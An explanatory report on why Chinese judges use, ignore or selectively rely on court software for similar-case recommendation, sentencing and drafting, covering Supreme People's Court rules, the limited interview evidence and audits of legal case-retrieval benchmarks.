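# Why Chinese judges trust, ignore or selectively use algorithmic recommendations

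## What does court software recommend to a Chinese judge, and is the judge bound by it?

Chinese courts give judges software that shows past rulings in similar cases, calculates a sentence, warns when a draft ruling differs from earlier ones, and drafts parts of the ruling. The software is part of a programme to digitise and automate the courts, officially called the smart court, which began in the mid-2010s. The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, leads the programme and also sets policy and rules for every court below it.

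Chinese courts have no single national software system. Xu et al. (2023), in *Exemplifying Objective Information Theory*, counted more than 3,000 courts, some 10,000 branch tribunals and over 13,000 information systems, from network security to case handling. Many places have their own tools for judges. 郑 (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, an article on technology companies in the courts, lists Shanghai's 206 system for criminal cases, Beijing's 睿法官 ("wise judge") and Hebei's 智审 ("smart trial"), among others. Judges in Shanghai and Hebei may see quite different things on the screen, so a finding about judges in one city may not hold in another.

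### Who decides a case

Most cases start in a basic court, the lowest of four levels. One judge hears the simpler cases alone, and a panel of three or more, sometimes including lay assessors, hears the rest. In both, the case-handling judge does most of the work. This judge receives the case, drafts the ruling and is held responsible for it afterwards. The other panel members also vote, but they rely heavily on what the case-handling judge presents to them.

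A Chinese court also has a chain of command. A division head runs each division (criminal, civil and so on), and a president runs the court. For many years these leaders read and approved draft rulings in cases they had not heard. The judicial responsibility system, a set of rules that the Supreme People's Court strengthened from 2015, cut back that practice and made judges personally answerable for their cases. As supervisors, leaders can still ask how a case is going, demand a search for similar rulings, and send a doubtful case to a meeting of the division's judges for advice, or to the adjudication committee.

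The adjudication committee, made up of the court's president and other senior judges, decides difficult or important cases. It normally works from a report by the judges who heard the case, without hearing the parties, and those judges must follow its decision. The case-handling judge who reads a recommendation may therefore not make the final decision, and may have to defend the ruling to colleagues who can see the same recommendation.

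### Four kinds of output in one theft case

An invented case can illustrate the software's outputs. Mr Li stole a phone and an electric scooter worth 8,000 yuan in total. He confessed, and the police recovered the scooter. Two years earlier, he had finished a prison term for another theft. Chinese criminal law allows at most three years in prison for a theft of this size, which gives the judge considerable discretion over the sentence.

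**Similar-case recommendation** software takes the charge and the facts from the electronic case file, scores past rulings by how closely they resemble the case, and automatically shows the judge the highest-scoring ones. For Mr Li, the screen might list a dozen theft rulings with the sums stolen and the sentences. The judge can open them, borrow their reasoning, or ignore them. In a similar-case search, which may use the same database, the judge starts the process and chooses the query. The difference matters legally because the SPC's rules impose a duty to search but no duty to read what the software offers unprompted.

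Sentencing software takes a list of case features: the offence, the value of the goods, the confession, the earlier conviction and the recovered scooter. It then recommends a sentence or a range, say nine to twelve months for Mr Li. The judge can adopt the recommendation, depart from it, or correct a feature and run the calculation again. University of Oxford's *China*, a country profile of justice technology, names two such tools, the 206 system and the Xiao Baogong Intelligent Sentencing Prediction System. The prosecutor will often propose a sentence for Mr Li as well. Unlike the software's recommendation, that proposal has standing in criminal procedure, especially when the defendant pleads guilty.

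A **deviation warning** requires a draft ruling. Suppose the judge drafts a sentence of eighteen months because Mr Li stole again so soon. The software compares the draft with past rulings in similar thefts and raises an alert if the sentence differs by more than a set amount. The judge can lower the sentence, check whether the software has misread the facts, or keep the eighteen months and be ready to give reasons. Depending on the local system, the alert may go only to the judge or also to the division head.

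The software uses the case file and the hearing record to draft the parts of a ruling that cover the parties, the facts and sometimes the reasoning. *A full-process intelligent trial system for smart court* (Wei, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that extracts information, classifies evidence, suggests questions, summarises the hearing, predicts the judgment and generates the document. A draft produced this way can include the predicted outcome. Courts have since moved to large language models. According to 郑, a district court in Zhuhai launched a platform built on its own model in September 2024. South China Morning Post's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* reports that the system in nearby Shenzhen, which also prepares documents, dates from the same year. Mr Li's judge would receive a paragraph explaining why the confession lowers the sentence and the earlier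 conviction raises it, and would then edit, delete or sign it.

### When a judge must look for similar rulings

China's legal system rests on codes, and past rulings do not in general bind later courts. Judges in different places nevertheless reached different results on like facts often enough for the SPC to act. In July 2020 it issued guiding opinions on similar-case search, which Library of Congress' *China* (2020) summarises article by article. Courts must search in four situations:

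- someone has proposed sending the case to the judges' meeting or the adjudication committee;
- the principles for deciding such a case are unclear or not yet uniform;
- the court president or a division head, acting as supervisor, demands a search;
- other relevant circumstances call for one.

A routine theft like Mr Li's meets none of the first three conditions, but it would meet one if the division head, uneasy about the eighteen months, asked for comparable rulings.

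The case-handling judge is responsible for the search and for the accuracy of its results. *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), a post on Susan Finder's blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, adds that the judge may use the database of the Supreme People's Court (SPC) or another one, and may search by keyword, article of law or related case. The search follows the court hierarchy, starting with guiding cases, which the SPC formally designates as models. Next come the SPC's other model cases and its own judgments, then cases and judgments from the province's high court, and then judgments of the next higher court and of the judge's own court. A judge who finds a similar case at one level can stop there. Except for guiding cases, rulings from the past three years take priority.

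The judge records the search results in the internal trial report or in a separate search report, which has to state the platform, the method and how the judge used the results. The parties and their lawyers cannot see the trial report.

A ruling's weight depends on which collection it comes from. Under the 2020 Chinese text, judges "refer to" (参照) guiding cases and "consider" (参考) the rest. In May 2024 the SPC added procedures for a new People's Court Case Database, a collection of edited cases it has vetted. SLW's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures* translates the main articles.

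| What the judge finds | What the judge owes it | What happens if a party cites it |
|---|---|---|
| SPC guiding case | Must refer to it, unless a later law or SPC interpretation conflicts with it | The judgment must state whether the court referred to it, and why |
| Other past rulings, under the 2020 rules | May consider it | The court may answer by any suitable means, including orally |
| Reference case in the 2024 database | Decides with reference to it; may borrow its reasoning but may not use it as the legal basis | The judgment's reasoning must respond |

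The 2024 procedures also appear to widen the duty to search. Article 19 requires courts to search the database "when hearing a case" and doesn't limit this to listed situations. In *Update on the People's Court Case Database*, Finder reads this more narrowly, as applying when a judge is already doing a similar-case search. SLW's translation favours the wider reading, under which Mr Li's judge would have to search even in a routine theft case. Under either reading, the duty is to search a small, hand-picked database (4,338 cases when Finder wrote), and judges don't have to get a software recommendation on how to decide the case.

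### The right to decline an AI output

The SPC's rules on AI itself date from 8 December 2022 and are titled in English *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields* (最高人民法院, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*, 2022). Under Article 5, AI may not decide in the judge's place, however far the technology develops. Its results can serve only as a reference, and judges make the ruling and bear responsibility for it. Every user may choose whether to use the software's help and may stop interacting with it at any time.

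On paper, then, Mr Li's judge can ignore all four outputs. The opinions oblige the courts, as institutions, to have a fairly complete set of AI tools by 2025 and a more advanced one by 2030. The "must" in China Daily's headline *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* refers to this obligation to build the tools.

The judge's freedom to disregard the software has limits, however. Article 5 allows AI results as a reference for both adjudication and the supervision of adjudication. Article 8 lists similar-case recommendation and drafting as help with handling cases. Article 10 puts deviation warnings under court management, along with automatic checks for irregular conduct and the control of corruption risks. A judge may dismiss a warning, but nothing in article 5 stops a division head from reading it. The twenty articles also provide no procedure for a judge whose superiors insist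 on the tool. Like the 2020 guidance, the opinions are a policy document and rank below the SPC's formal judicial interpretations.

Some scholars think the real purpose of the reforms is to manage judges. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) argues that they turn courts into "algorithmically managed bureaucracies", in which uniformity and control increasingly outweigh a judge's discretion. The 2022 text gives this reading some support, since article 8 lists a uniform standard of adjudication among its aims. But the text doesn't show how often supervisors pressure judges who depart from the software's output.

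Official policy has followed article 5 since then. In March 2026 the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must keep an assisting role, and Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports his warning that reliance on algorithms could compromise fairness. Two months later, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide to AI agents that 孟 and 刘 (2026) drafted for a Shenzhen court and its academic partners, warned that core judicial powers could be "hollowed out" if agents took over too much.

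### The claim that judges must consult AI

In July 2022, five months before the SPC's opinions on AI, the foreign press gave a much stronger account of the judge's duties. Chen reported in a South China Morning Post story, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, that AI had a role in every verdict. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited that newspaper and wrote that judges were supposed to consult an AI system before passing sentence and had to explain in writing if they rejected its advice.

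The newspaper's source was an article in an engineering journal by Xu Jianfeng, director of the SPC's information centre. Chen quotes Xu's statement that the system "now connects to the desk of every working judge". That does not show that every judge consults its recommendations, since a judge can use the same network all day for electronic files and office paperwork without looking at one.

The Supreme People's Court's rules do not support the claim. In July 2022, its 2020 guidance on similar cases was in force. That guidance required judges to search for similar cases in four situations, and a keyword query was enough. The closest it came to requiring a written explanation was that, when a party cited a guiding case, the judgment had to say why the court had or had not referred to it. That explanation responds to a lawyer's argument, not to a software recommendation. The December opinions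 then gave judges an express right to decline, which is hard to reconcile with a general duty to consult.

A local court could still have imposed a similar requirement. The Chinese law firm Han Kun notes that Jiangsu's high court issued its own rule on mandatory search reports in July 2020. A court could also have set up its software so that a judge had to type a reason before a warning would close. Xu may have had such a system in mind, but the claim is wrong as a description of the national rules. Its first half has been closer to the truth since 2024, because article 19 of the database procedures appears to make consultation mandatory, but only of a collection of cases.

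### Trust, use, reliance and compliance

A judge can follow all of these rules and still give the results no weight, so four terms need separate definitions. Trust is the judge's belief that an output is good enough to act on. Use means opening the tool and looking at its output. Reliance means letting the output affect the ruling. Compliance means doing what a rule or a superior requires, such as running a search and filing the report.

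Trust, use, reliance and compliance can each occur without the others. If the division head orders a search in Mr Li's case, the judge may run it, file the report and keep the eighteen-month sentence, which is use and compliance without reliance. If the judge thinks the software's range is too low but cuts the sentence to twelve months to avoid questions about the warning, he or she is relying on the software without trusting it. A judge may also think the software is sound but never open it, because a simple theft case is not difficult.

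Someone other than the judge may run the search. Yuan (2022) wrote *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts* as a law student who had interned in courts at three of the four levels, in three cities. Yuan often ran the similar-case searches, and the judge's assistant usually reviewed the results before passing them on. A search log in such a court would record the intern's searches as the judge's.

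Yuan also saw judges and assistants rely on past rulings before any SPC rule required a search. At one of the SPC's circuit courts in 2018, an assistant working on a complicated retrial cited several high court rulings to support her proposed result and answered a contrary ruling point by point. She did this in an internal report, and Yuan regretted that this analysis would not appear in the judgment. In 2019 a judge there told Yuan that a court leader had instructed everyone to attach a list of similar cases to such reports. After that, someone might have attached a list only to follow the instruction, not because the cases had persuaded them.

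Judges' answers show the same ambiguity. Finder asked a small and, in her word, "unscientific" sample of experienced judges in major cities about the case database. All said they would refer to it, because the rules require them to and because it helps with similar cases. Under the 2024 procedures, using database cases also counts in judges' performance evaluations, which gives judges a reason to cite the cases whatever their merit.

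Agreement between the software and the ruling also doesn't show that the judge followed the software. Suppose the software computes ten months for Mr Li and the judge imposes ten months. The judge may have followed the recommendation, or both may have reached the same sentence by applying the SPC's sentencing guidelines to the same facts. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know what sentence the judge had in mind before seeing the software's figure.

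## How many judges use the recommendations, and for which cases?

There seems to be no representative national survey of how many Chinese judges use recommendation software. The direct evidence comes from a handful of conversations with judges, and most of the researchers who report them don't say how many judges they spoke to. By these accounts, in the late 2010s many judges in at least one city used commercial search sites because their court's own software for finding similar cases was poor, and some judges in Jiangsu province had not used their court's system.

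Both findings come from Zuo Weimin, a law professor at Sichuan University. In *热与冷* ("Hot and cold"), Zuo (2019) contrasts the official enthusiasm for legal AI with what he heard in the courts. In one unnamed city, some judges told him that the similar-case software had obvious faults, chiefly that it could not find close matches. Many judges there used companies' search platforms on the public internet instead. The Jiangsu judges worked in basic courts. Their answer is more surprising because Zuo lists Jiangsu's system, along with Shanghai's 206 system, as a showcase of the whole programme.

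Zuo gives no quantities beyond "some" and "many", and he doesn't say how he chose the judges. He wrote about the city interviews in 2018, so they predate the SPC's guidance on similar-case search, its case database and the use of language models to draft rulings. He doesn't oppose the technology, though, and has helped assess bids for state-funded court technology projects. He wants law schools to bring in statisticians and computer scientists to help improve the tools.

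The judges who went to commercial sites were still looking for past rulings, but a count of log-ins to their court's own software would have missed those searches. Such a count would overstate judges' own use where interns run the searches, as in Yuan's courts.

Benjamin Chen of the University of Hong Kong gave a similar account in the Judicature International interview *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* (2021). He said outsiders can't see the tools judges use and have to rely on what judges tell them. That feedback had "generally not been very positive" because the software found cases of the right general kind, but not ones close enough to help. Chen didn't name any courts or give any figures.

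In *从经验理性到数字理性* ("From the rationality of experience to digital rationality"), Xiao, Ji and Niu (2024) write from the Hongkou District court in Shanghai about software that recommends similar cases inside the case-handling system. They list difficulties with its infrastructure, how it processes information, how its algorithms are governed and how its results are cited. Complaints therefore continued after the early systems, at least in Shanghai, but we can't tell from a list of faults how many of their colleagues had stopped using the software.

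### Who has asked judges, and about what

Researchers' limited access to judges explains some of the gaps in the evidence. For *Smart courts, smart justice*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Papagianneas (2024) planned fieldwork at several sites in China to study how automated tools shape judges' decisions, but the pandemic prevented it. In 2022 Papagianneas sent a short, open-ended questionnaire to a few judges around the country through people who knew them personally. Only one judge replied, describing smart courts as a technical answer to technical problems and either avoiding the questions about fairness or giving technical answers to them. The others refused because their superiors objected to the link with Leiden and would not give permission. Senior Chinese academics with decades of research in the courts told Papagianneas that their presence there had become a problem too.

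The few answers that exist may be biased, because a judge who talks to a researcher either has a superior's approval or trusts the researcher enough to do without it. Judges with approval have a reason to be polite about the court's software, while those without it are freer to complain and may also be more discontented than most. Neither Zuo nor Chen says which kind of judge he heard from.

Chen's best-known survey, with Zhiyu Li of Durham University, covered roughly 1,000 internet users and more than 100 people seeking legal aid, but no judges, so it doesn't measure judges' use of the recommendations. Most of the legal-aid seekers said they would believe a human over a machine if the two disagreed.

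The largest set of interviews, with 51 judges and judges' assistants, was about being short of time rather than about algorithmic recommendations (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024, *An exploration of the antecedents and consequences of judges' time poverty at work*). The table lists this study alongside others that questioned judges or observed them at work.

| Source | Where and when | Number of judges | What it tells us about use |
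|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo | One unnamed city and basic courts in Jiangsu; 2019 or earlier | Not given | Many in the city used commercial search sites; some in Jiangsu had not used the court's system |
| Judicature International | No court named | Not given | Feedback on similar-case search was mostly unfavourable |
| Zhang and colleagues | North, central and south-east China; April 2021 to August 2022 | 51, including assistants | No question about recommendations; complaints about clumsy digital systems |
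| Papagianneas | Judges in various places; 2022 | One reply | General views of smart courts only |
| Yuan | Courts at three levels, in three cities | Observed as an intern, no count | Interns and assistants ran searches for judges |
| Finder | Experienced judges in major cities | A small sample | All said they would refer to the SPC's case database |

The last row covers a collection of cases that the rules direct judges to consult, so it provides little evidence about judges' use of software that makes recommendations unprompted.

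Researchers have surveyed Chinese judges on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Cheng Jinhua in which 82% of judges and 73% of judges' assistants called their workload in 2020 heavy or hard to bear. Researchers could use a similar survey to ask about software.

### Search, sentencing and drafting

Almost everything judges have told researchers about recommendations concerns the search for similar cases, and they have said much less about sentencing. Zuo wrote in 2019 that Chinese courts were mostly not yet using systems that could predict a ruling. If he was right, few judges at that time could have had a computed sentence to accept or reject. He also cites another scholar's view that Shanghai's 206 system mainly checked whether evidence met the formal requirements and could not assess its substance well. A Shanghai judge who told an interviewer "I use the 206 system" might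 therefore have meant the evidence check and never have looked at a recommended sentence.

No one in the table reports what judges do with deviation warnings or automatic hearing transcripts. Transcription would need a separate count anyway, because keeping the record is mainly the clerk's job.

Drafting is the only task for which regular use has been reported. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models*, describe a court in Shenzhen that systematically uses a language model to write judicial opinions. The judge first decides the case, the model then writes reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them. Liu and Li expect judges to keep working in this order. Unlike similar-case search, drafting gives the judge text that someone has to write anyway, without requiring the judge to read a dozen other rulings first.

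But "systematic" describes the court's use of the system, and some of its judges could still avoid it. The South China Morning Post's headline figure for Shenzhen, cases handled 50% faster, doesn't show how many judges use it either. Courts had made similar claims before, and Chen said in Judicature International that he and Li were "a little skeptical" of official reports that the time to resolve a case had fallen by half.

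More judges probably use drafting tools than similar-case recommendation, given what judges have to do to use each one. Confirming this would require comparing the use of both tools in the same court over the same period.

### Routine cases and unfamiliar ones

The judge in Mr Li's theft case probably doesn't need software, because a criminal judge in a basic court hears theft cases all the time and knows roughly what sentence is usual. The same judge might welcome help with a first case about, say, stolen video game items.

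Judges and others do look for past rulings in difficult, complex or new kinds of case. Gu Peidong (2018), in *判例自发性运用现象的生成与效应* ("How the spontaneous use of precedents arises, and its effects"), describes people on all sides of a case citing earlier rulings though no rule requires it. He attributes this partly to the online publication of judgments and partly to gaps in the written law, and he thinks the practice is especially good at resolving such cases. His description covers past rulings however people find them, whether through a keyword search, a colleague or a software recommendation.

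The software appears to be weakest in these cases. Shuai Yinan (2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度* ("The real possibilities and necessary limits of AI assistance in judging"), argues that the systems can supply a fairly standard procedure and a standard way of deciding, but struggle to recognise and reason about complex, high-profile and novel cases. The article is a scholar's analysis and does not survey judges. If Shuai is right, a judge could have good reason to skip the recommendations both in a routine theft, where the answer is familiar, and in a novel dispute, where the software has little to offer.

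The Supreme People's Court's 2020 guidance requires judges to search for similar past rulings in certain cases, most of them difficult. If a court released its usage records, they might therefore show more searches in hard cases, but some judges would have searched because they wanted help and others because the rule required it. To separate the two groups, a researcher would need figures from before the rule took effect or from cases it doesn't cover.

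A judge's experience may matter as well, since a new judge has fewer past cases to remember. None of the studies in the table compares new judges with experienced ones, and the limited evidence is mixed. Finder's favourable answers came from experienced judges, while the person Yuan saw arguing most carefully from past rulings was an assistant. New judges also get guidance from the judges who train them. One interviewee told Zhang and colleagues about copying a mentor's way of working without knowing the reason, because there was no time to think about it. A judge trained like that may also copy a mentor's habit of using or ignoring the software.

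### Fifty-one interviews about shortage of time

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 51 people for one to three hours each. Thirty-three worked in basic courts, 17 in intermediate courts and one in a high court. Ten tried criminal cases and 19 tried civil ones. The other 22 were enforcement judges, who make losing parties comply with judgments and would have little occasion to consult a recommended sentence. The average length of service was just under seven years. The researchers chose people for their recent experience of handling cases and stopped when further interviews added nothing new. This method is sound for finding out what kinds of problems judges have, but not for estimating what share of judges have them.

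Interviewers typically asked judges whether they felt short of time, what caused it and what effects it had. Digital systems came up among the causes. The researchers describe platforms that were complicated to use, with confusing screens and unclear steps, and that added technical chores to the judges' existing work. One interviewee described repeatedly going into the system to click on each item as it came due. In the longer extracts that Zhang and colleagues published with the article, the same person says that assistants spend nearly every day on such work. The complaint is about electronic files and sending documents to the parties, not directly about recommendations, but people who already spend so much time on these systems may not welcome another screen to check.

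The interviews suggest that lack of reading time is an obstacle to using similar-case search. One enforcement judge said that the judgments to be enforced could run to fifty or sixty pages, and that there was time to read only a small part of them. A judge with so little time seems unlikely to work through a screenful of rulings from other courts.

Complicated cases suffer the most. A civil judge told the researchers that these cases need close examination, but compared how judges actually handle them to cutting a tree back to bare branches and leaving the leaves alone. Performance targets add to the pressure, and another judge reported being expected to close cases in half the time the law allows. Search would be most useful in complicated cases, but judges already have to leave work undone in them.

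Automated drafting looks more attractive than similar-case recommendations to judges who are short of time. One judge wrote judgments entirely in overtime. Another spent working hours in hearings and wrote at lunchtime and in the evening. A usable first draft would reduce the work these two do in their own time, whereas a list of similar cases would add to it.

In some cases, the person using the software may be the judge's assistant. A criminal judge said that assistants did the real work in some simple cases and that the judge only went through the formalities. If software helps with cases like those, the assistant sees its output, and a judge who is asked about it may have to guess.

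The researchers asked how the judges coped. Reported answers include pushing for a settlement before the hearing, cutting back on mediation during the trial, giving some cases less care, skipping formalities, and ruling before feeling ready to. Thirty-seven per cent worked overtime. None of the reported answers mentions recommendation software. If it had been saving these judges much time, one or two of them would probably have brought it up. That is weak evidence, since nobody asked about it and more than two-fifths of the sample were enforcement judges. The interviews also ended in August 2022, about two years before the Shenzhen drafting system, so they can't show whether judges who complained then about writing judgments at night have since started using a language model for the first draft.

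### Little resistance and little use

There is little sign that Chinese judges openly opposed court technology when it arrived. China had no strong tradition of the rule of law and no long-established legal elite to defend older ways of working, and the push for technology came from the top. Even so, some judges in Jiangsu had not used their court's system, and some judges elsewhere used a commercial site.

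The judges who are supposed to use the software usually don't decide whether to install it. Zuo mentions an agreement that the high courts of Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui made with iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, to bring AI into their courts. They didn't need the consent of basic court judges. A judge who then finds a recommendation useless doesn't need to object, because it is easier to leave it unopened, which the SPC's opinions have expressly allowed since December 2022. Objecting could also be risky. When Papagianneas, a foreign researcher, sent judges a questionnaire, their superiors decided whether they could answer it. Where superiors have that control, judges' public silence is poor evidence that they approve of the software.

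A court may not lose much when its judges ignore the software. Papagianneas summarises an argument by Stern and colleagues (2021) that smart courts serve more to win political credit for technical achievement than to improve how courts run. If that is even partly true, much of the credit comes when the court announces the system, and low use afterwards does little harm to the people who bought it.

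Judges cannot always leave the tools unused without being noticed, however. Fan Chuanming, in *被敞视的法官* ("Judges in full view"), describes how digital systems let supervisors follow a case while it is in progress, where earlier they mostly checked before and after. The systems show each stage on a screen and record what the judge does. Judges will find it hard to skip a step that the system records, such as filing a required search report, but the system does not record whether they read the results carefully or give them any weight.

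Fan's account and Zuo's can therefore both be true of the same court. If most judges there file the search report without changing their drafts, the court's records will show high use of the tool even though few judges read its results.

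## Why do judges find the recommended cases irrelevant?

Judges who dismiss the recommended cases mostly complain that the matches are not close enough to help, as Zuo and Benjamin Chen both heard. Part of the problem is that the software usually compares whole case descriptions, while the judge may need help with one disputed point that takes up a few lines of the file.

### From the case file to a ranked list

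In another invented case, Ms Zhao sues Mr Sun for 200,000 yuan plus interest. She has a bank record of the transfer but no loan contract. Mr Sun admits receiving the money but says she was repaying an older debt. Under the SPC's rules on private lending, a lender may sue on a transfer record alone. Once the borrower produces evidence that the money was for something else, however, the lender has to prove that there was a loan. The judge wants earlier rulings on how much evidence Mr Sun must produce before the burden of proof returns to Ms Zhao.

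The software first extracts facts and claims from the file: the type of dispute, the parties, the sum, the dates and what each side asks for. Mr Sun's denial may take up only one sentence, while Ms Zhao's interest calculation runs to two pages. If the software makes its recommendation before he files his defence, the file doesn't yet contain the disputed point.

It then turns the extracted text into something a computer can compare. There are three common ways to do this:

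- It can keep the words themselves. "Loan", "transfer" and "interest" appear in nearly every ruling on a private loan, so they do little to pick out the rulings that the judge needs.
- It can fill in a list of labelled elements, such as "written contract: no" and "paid by bank transfer: yes". This works well if someone has created a label for a dispute over the purpose of a transfer, and otherwise the point disappears.
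- It can have a language model convert the text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One vector often stands for a whole document, and a single sentence of denial may hardly change it.

Next, the software scores each past ruling against the new case. To compare words, it usually uses a formula called BM25, which gives a ruling points for each word that also appears in the new case, with more points for rare words, and adjusts for the ruling's length. To compare vectors, it typically measures the angle between the two lists of numbers, and a smaller angle means a higher score. It then sorts the rulings by score and shows the judge the top of the list. In many systems, a quick method first collects perhaps a hundred candidates, and a slower model then puts them in order.

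A simple way to measure the result is precision at k, the share of the first k results that are relevant:

precision at k = relevant rulings among the first k ÷ k

Suppose that seven of the first ten rulings in Ms Zhao's case are about calculating interest and three are about the burden of proof. If only the rulings on the burden of proof count as relevant, precision at 10 is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. But it could be 1.0 for the same ten rulings if the developers count any private loan paid by bank transfer as relevant. The developers could then report excellent results to a court whose judges find most of the list useless.

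### What judges say is wrong

The judges Zuo spoke to in one city also told him that the cases came mostly from Henan, Shandong and a few other provinces, and that they clustered in some years and were missing from others.

Judges object to cases from other provinces partly because those cases have no authority over them. According to China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019), judges are supposed to be consistent with the rulings of their own court and the courts above it, and with cases meant as guidance. A ruling by a county court in Henan is none of these to a judge in another province. It may contain good reasoning, but the judge can't tell a division head that the court has to follow it. Neither BM25 nor a comparison of vectors takes account of the court hierarchy, so developers have to add a filter or give extra points to rulings from the right courts. Even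 that won't help if the software's collection has few local rulings, as the judges' description suggests.

The missing years also look like a gap in the data. They matter because the SPC's 2020 guidance gives priority to rulings from the past three years, and because the law changes. The SPC replaced its ceiling on interest for private loans in August 2020. A 2018 ruling on a loan like Ms Zhao's could match her case almost word for word and apply a ceiling that no longer exists. Unless the software checks which legal rules a decision applied, it will rank that ruling near the top of its recommendations.

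Conflicting rulings are less clearly a failure of retrieval. The contrary ruling that the assistant in Yuan's account had to answer was relevant, and a search that hid it would have been worse for her. But she can't tell from similarity scores which ruling is better reasoned or whether a higher court has since settled the question.

I would expect judges to complain about long lists too, but neither Zuo nor Finder reports one who did. A long list is tolerable if the ranking is good, because the judge can stop after the first few cases. At a precision of 0.3, the judge in Ms Zhao's case has to look through seven irrelevant rulings on interest to find three useful ones. The judges who told Zhang and colleagues about their workload had little time for that.

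Some of these faults come from the published judgments. Zuo points out that China's public judgments website covers some kinds of case well, such as drink-driving, but leaves out many official-corruption cases and lawsuits against the government. Published judgments also omit much of what decided the case, because the internal trial report and the discussions of the panel and the adjudication committee are not online. If a court ruled for a lender mainly because of something in the trial report, the software has no access to that reason and may match the ruling to a case where it doesn't apply.

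Published rulings can also contain mistakes. Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* (2020) reports that a legal blogger accused at least 20 courts of citing an SPC opinion that did not exist. If the blogger was right, a search could have returned several rulings that agreed because they repeated the same error. A judge would need to check the original source to notice, which few have time to do.

The evidence for all of this is thin. In *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice*, Papagianneas (2021) reviewed 55 Chinese articles on smart courts, most of them from 2018 and 2019, and found that only six included a case study, a survey or visits to courts. Scholars were debating whether software would make rulings too uniform while hardly anyone had checked whether it found the right cases. However, Papagianneas cites SPC documents from 2020 that call for recommending similar cases more precisely.

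### Why the matches stayed poor

One reason is that developers mostly used general-purpose technology. Zuo wrote that products on the market took little account of what is special about law, and that developers still built their maps of legal concepts by hand, from the top down. To cover Ms Zhao's case, someone would have had to foresee disputes over the purpose of a transfer, define them and link them to the rules on proof. Chinese law has thousands of such points.

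That work needs people who know both law and software. Ye (2022), in *智慧法院建设中的实践难题与破解路径* ("Practical problems in building smart courts, and ways out of them"), found that courts in a city identified only as "B" promoted the tools strongly but made limited use of them. He attributes this partly to friction between legal and technical expertise and a lack of drive within the courts. A court that installs software mainly because its superiors want it has less reason to spend months telling engineers which matches were wrong.

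Commercial products have had similar problems. *类案检索技术研究综述* (2024), a survey of case-retrieval technology, compares the public judgments website with two legal databases, Faxin and PKULaw. It finds that most of the many search platforms are at an early stage and lack stable algorithms that can explain their results. In an interview for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, the Beijing law professor Zhuhao Wang said that Faxin also supplies software that notifies judges of similar cases. Wang thought that judges might not like using AI if its error rate stayed high, because it would only get in their way. Wang's prediction fits what Zuo had heard from judges who used commercial sites.

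The article by Xiao, Ji and Niu is valuable because all three work at Shanghai's Hongkou District court. Xiao belongs to the court's leadership group, while Ji works in the commercial division and Niu in the civil division, where loan disputes are common. They see the recommendation platform as a tool for reasoning by analogy, in which a judge applies the law in the same way to two cases because they are alike in legally relevant ways. By that standard, a ruling on interest is not similar to Ms Zhao's case, however many facts they share.

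Their proposed remedies correspond fairly well to the steps of retrieval. For the data, they would build on the SPC's People's Court Case Database. For representation and scoring, they would base the search on a graph of case elements, which maps the facts, claims and legal issues in a case and the links between them. They also want deviation warnings built around particular situations that judges face.

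The graph is the most promising of these for the main complaint. In Ms Zhao's case, it could link the transfer to Mr Sun's claim about an older debt, and that claim to the burden of proof. The software could then look for rulings with the same links and rank those about interest lower. The labour Zuo described would remain, although language models can probably now do much of the labelling people used to do by hand. Someone with legal training would still need to check whether the software had picked the right point of dispute, since a mistake there would spoil the whole list.

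### What tests of retrieval show

Researchers test retrieval systems on collections where people have graded how relevant each past ruling is to a given case. The best recent systems score highly, but an audit in *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval* (Liu, Tan and Liu, 2026) suggests that these scores measure legal similarity less well than they seem to.

The audit's main measure, NDCG at 10, gives relevant rulings more weight if they are nearer the top of the list or have a higher grade, whereas precision counts all ten places equally. The weighted total is then divided by the total for the best possible order. Suppose the three useful rulings in Ms Zhao's case have the same grade, sit in places 4, 7 and 9, and are the only useful ones in the pool. The list scores about 0.5. If the software moves them to places 1, 2 and 3, the score rises to 1.0, while precision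 at 10 stays at 0.3. A score of 0.88 therefore doesn't mean that 88% of the results are relevant.

Liu and colleagues compared trained systems with a crude rule. The rule puts every past ruling with the same criminal charge as the new case first, and uses BM25 to order the rulings within each group. It involves no trained model. They ran the comparison on three Chinese test collections, with these scores:

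| Test collection | Cases searched for | BM25 alone | Same charge first | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCaRDv2 | 160 | 0.742 | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| LeCaRDv1 | 104 | 0.682 | 0.820 | 0.845 |
| CAIL2022 | 40 | 0.764 | 0.831 | 0.851 |

The crude rule closed 99.2% of the gap between BM25 and the best system, a research model called KELLER, on LeCaRDv2, and 84.3% on LeCaRDv1. It also came fairly close on CAIL2022, but 40 cases are too few to conclude much from.

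This happens largely because of how LeCaRDv2's graders defined relevance. Their guidelines reserve the top grades for rulings that match on the key elements of the crime, which mostly determine the charge. Liu and colleagues point out that a system can score very well on this test by getting the charge right, though they don't claim that KELLER works by matching charges.

A judge with a theft case gets little use from being shown other theft cases without knowing which of them help. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this by keeping only candidates with the same charge. On LeCaRDv2, this shrank the lead of KELLER, one of the strongest research systems, over BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, from 0.103 to 0.026. On the other two collections, they could not distinguish KELLER's lead from zero. So once the charge is settled, KELLER is only slightly better than BM25, if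 at all. I think this is the closest anyone has come to measuring what judges have been complaining about.

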